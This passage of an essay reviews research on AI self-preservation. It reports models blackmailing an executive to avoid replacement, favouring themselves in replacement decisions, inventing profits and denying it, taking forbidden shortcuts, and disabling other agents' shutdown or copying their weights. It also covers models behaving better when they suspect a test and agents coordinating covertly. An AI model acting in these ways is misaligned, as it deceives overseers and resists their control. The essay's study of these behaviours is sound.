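Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, is the source of the blackmail test, in which an AI agent learns of an executive's affair from a fictional company's email. The team tested 16 models from several developers, varying whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's new direction conflicted with the goal it had assigned to the model. When the model faced both replacement and a goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Either condition alone could also produce harmful behaviour.

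In one version of the test, the replacement explicitly shared the model's goal. A model reasoning only from that goal should have accepted replacement, because the work would continue without it. Many models still resorted to blackmail in some runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash often did so after wrongly asserting that its replacement had different goals, so some of the blackmail may have come from faulty reasoning from a goal rather than a wish to survive.

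Anthropic reported a similar result in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model). Opus 4 blackmailed in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values, and it did so more often when the replacement seemed to have different values. Anthropic also reported that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but that the researchers had designed the scenario to leave it only blackmail or accepting replacement.

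Such a result can nearly rule out one source while barely separating the two most likely ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone considers the four sources equally likely. They expect a model to use blackmail to avoid being replaced by a like-minded successor in 60% of runs if the cause is a selected drive, 50% if it is imitation, 30% if it is a rewarded habit and 5% if it is reasoning about a goal. After seeing one run with blackmail, they should lower the probability of reasoning about a goal from 25% to about 3%, and raise that of a selected drive to 41% and of imitation to 34%.

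In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tried to detect self-preservation without staging a crisis. They asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored up to five percentage points better on a set of benchmarks. Each model faced the decision twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. Both systems' scores stayed the same each time, so a model that judged only by the evidence should have given the same recommendation in both roles.

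A model's self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which it recommended keeping the old system when cast as the old system and installing the new one when cast as the new one. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often raised the costs and risks of switching when cast as the old system, but dismissed those concerns when cast as the replacement.

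Chance can't explain this pattern. A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, but it would argue against itself in both roles just as often, which Migliarini and colleagues found almost never happened. They also asked models to judge as outsiders. When the improvement was small, gpt-oss-20b often preferred the old system even as an outsider, so some reluctance to switch is ordinary caution. When the improvement was larger, it chose the new system as an outsider but was less willing to when it was the system being replaced.

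Imitation may still explain much of the bias. A model told that it is the deployed system may take this as a cue to argue for that system, as a barrister argues for whichever side has hired her. Researchers could test this by giving the model the role of a human employee responsible for one of the two systems. If the bias were just as large in that role, it would be misleading to call it self-preservation.

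In two models, more reasoning went with less bias. Qwen3-30B's rate was 76.6% in the version that answers directly and 33.2% in the version trained to reason first. Making gpt-oss-20b reason for longer reduced its rate from 69.8% to 37.9%. If the bias came from models reasoning that they should survive to achieve their goals, more reasoning should have made it stronger. Instead, it seems to have helped them notice that their role was irrelevant to the evidence, or that someone was testing them.

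Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the direct version's rate by 8.7 percentage points and the reasoning version's by 16.5, though the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs. An instruction to accept replacement had more effect, reducing the rate to 32.1% for the direct version and 3.2% for the reasoning version. In Google DeepMind's shutdown test, by contrast, models always complied once the instructions put shutdown first. One possible reason for the difference is that the role-swap test asks for an opinion, which leaves more room for argument than an order to stop.

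Migliarini and colleagues also used real product names and published benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed being replaced by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any replacement, including some with lower scores than its own. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect too much deference rather than good judgement.

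### When survival is the theme of the test

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, made the threat to the model much more prominent. They had four models act as a company's financial manager and told them they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. Each model prepared reports covering two profitable years and then three years of losses, and the team repeated this five times per model.

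All the reports for the profitable years were accurate. The models invented profits in 7 of 20 reports for the first year of losses, 10 for the second and 14 for the third. They often also altered the original data. When the team later confronted them with the evidence, three of the four models denied having changed anything.

These are serious failures for a financial agent, but they are weak evidence of a wish to survive. The models had no reason to lie in profitable years, whether or not they were trying to avoid dismissal. A model aiming to please the board or make a profit could have behaved the same way. Comparing loss-making years with and without the threat of dismissal would isolate the threat's effect.

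The same team then wrote 1,000 test cases by combining 20 fields such as healthcare and finance, 10 roles for the AI and 5 kinds of crisis. In each case the model had to choose between an ethical action that might lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that would preserve it. It had to choose twice, first in a thought that users would see and then in an "inner" thought that would stay hidden and guide its real actions.

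| Model | Harmful choice in the visible thought | Harmful choice in the inner thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| Grok 4 | 2.7% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 25.3% | 1.3% |

Lu and colleagues asked for a public thought and a secret one, hoping to uncover thinking that models normally conceal. But this is almost a request for a two-faced character, and a model that is good at fiction will supply one. The last row supports this reading, since that Qwen model made far more harmful choices in public than in secret. The results show that many models can readily portray a machine that will do anything to survive, as imitation predicts. They reveal much less about what the models would do if nobody had asked for such a character.

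### When the setting is ordinary work

By contrast, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made the tests in *Instrumental Choices* as dull as possible. They built seven office tasks, such as preventing a cloud service from running out of budget or completing analyses before a computer goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. For example, an agent could get more budget by taking credits from another team, or submit its analyses by tampering with the controls that would shut down its computer.

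They then changed one feature at a time. Each version of the tests had 210 runs, from ten models doing seven tasks three times.

| Change | Effect on the use of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
| Policy permits the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The policy is vague | +4.8 |
| The task becomes critically important | 0 |
| The critical task also becomes a matter of existence | −0.5 |
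| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

Agents took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. In one budget task where the procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team without permission, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

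In 74 of the 83 cases where a review of the records confirmed a shortcut, the agent had already tried the official procedure, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to the task in what it wrote. This fits both a rewarded habit of getting past obstacles and reasoning from the goal of the task. A self-preservation drive produced by selection fits much less well, because language about existence made no apparent difference.

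That last result deserves some caution. The existential wording produced one fewer case than the version it was compared with. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real increase of a percentage point or two. Also, most of the tasks concerned a budget, a deadline or a service rather than the agent's own survival.

The lack of an effect still contrasts with the Palisade test, where warning the model that it would never run again made resistance more common. Imitation could explain the difference, because a line about existence may not be enough to make a set of budget documents resemble a story.

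Simple changes also reduced shortcut-taking. When the researchers repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked, and so less need for a shortcut, had the same effect.

### When another system faces shutdown

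None of the four sources obviously predicts that a model will protect a different model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) reported that all eight models they tested protected another model at least some of the time. The researchers gave each model a routine job that affected another AI agent. In one scenario, the model had to grade the other agent's work, and a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In another, the model was moving files off a server that was about to close and was supposed to leave the other agent's weights behind.

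Nobody asked the models to protect the other agent. Company files or stored memories described their past work with it, including how well it had cooperated. Some models inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown or copied its weights to another server. Fortune (2026) reports that some graded honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought they were alone. Models more often protected agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Models were also more likely to protect themselves when another agent was present.

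A replication with five models found the same general pattern, though some rates differed considerably. A follow-up by the original team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use for real work.

In October 2026 newspapers reported a related study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) names Thilo Hagendorff of Stuttgart as the researcher behind it. According to AOinform's Russian-language report *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), agents that had to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases. They did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final.

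According to *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), an article in the right-wing German magazine ZUERST!, the agents had no task that the shutdown would have interrupted. The article also reports that explicitly banning interference reduced sabotage but didn't end it, and that describing the shutdown as routine reduced it too. If this account is accurate, an unfinished task can't explain the results.

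### Kinship, loyalty or conscience?

Hamilton's rule explains the honeybee's sacrifice by a history in which helping relatives spread the helper's genes. An AI model that protects another system at some risk to itself behaves similarly, but developers have not selected models over many generations for saving their copies or near copies from deletion. A disposition that arose through such selection should also be strongest towards copies and weaker towards models from other companies, much as *r* is lower for cousins than for siblings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for a newer Gemini fits this pattern, but so does an employee's loyalty to a company's products.

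The replication also tested whether models specially favour other AI systems. The researchers replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI agent. This counts strongly against kinship or solidarity among machines as an explanation, and suggests that the models treated the other agent as they would a colleague.

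Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the immediate cause either, at least in one small model. The replication team tested Olmo 3 7B after each stage of its later training. The rates of four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, 17.5 after direct preference optimisation and 15.1 in the finished model. The tendency was therefore present before RL began, and RL changed the total little. During training, however, the model became less likely to copy weights and more likely to behave well only under observation. The tendency could have come from pretraining or from fine-tuning on answers written by other AI models, which may themselves have been trained with RL.

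That leaves loyalty and moral objection, and each has some support. A model that imitates loyalty should protect good colleagues more than bad ones, and Potter and colleagues found this. If a model has a moral objection to shutting down an agent, its behavior should depend less on how cooperative that agent has been and more on whether the shutdown is permanent. The Stuttgart and Oxford results fit the second prediction. AOinform reports that one agent compared shutting down another system to murder if doing so destroyed data connected with that system's memory or identity.

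The two motives would also probably lead a model to act differently. Someone with a moral objection can refuse, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes did, calling the shutdown unethical. Secretly raising a colleague's grade looks more like loyalty, though people also break rules in secret for moral reasons. An experiment could vary both the other agent's record and the permanence of the shutdown to measure how much each matters.

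Models could have learned both attitudes from human writing, and training in ethics could have strengthened the second. The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers attribute the behaviour to patterns of action and argument in training data. Imitation therefore best explains why models protect other systems, out of the four sources in the table. Reasoning from a goal could contribute, since a cooperative agent is useful to work with, but it doesn't explain why models also protect uncooperative agents.

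### What happens outside tests

Incidents outside planned tests of self-preservation are another kind of evidence, because nobody designed them to threaten a model's existence. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how one agent set up a hidden message board to communicate with the others. Another reasoned that it should continue the attack, citing its peers' actions as justification.

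The justification matters because it concerned other agents' conduct, not danger to the agent itself. This resembles social learning in animals, where one animal responds to another's reaction. An agent that would stop when alone might therefore carry on in a group, even if none of the agents had a drive to survive.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also reports findings by the UK AI Security Institute about Anthropic's Mythos 5. During cybersecurity tests, the model pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attempted attack. Copies of it also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. These cases show agents exceeding their authority and finding ways to work together. Both behaviors would make shutdown harder if agents ever resisted it, but they are not evidence that these agents wanted to stay on.

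### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The suspicion alone might not explain the gap, since the runs may have differed in other ways. In the role-swap test, however, Migliarini and colleagues changed only the prompt. When they told Qwen3-30B that it was taking part in an evaluation, the reasoning version's self-preservation rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the direct version's hardly changed.

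More realistic tests reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. In 1,680 runs, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear remarks about being tested, but they acknowledge that a model could have had suspicions it never expressed. Outside judges who reviewed Biyani and colleagues' tests found the ones built from real developer conversations harder to recognise as tests than the ones built from benchmarks. But the models in those tests were taking over work that they may not have done themselves, and in the benchmark tests their commands had no effect. They might respond differently to a shutdown that interrupted days of their own work.

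Learning a model's reasons from what it writes is also becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Biyani and colleagues found that 52% of the non-compliant responses on software repairs gave no reason. In 385 of the 502 non-compliant responses from trials without a signature check, the agent carried on with its work without refusing or asking for more time.
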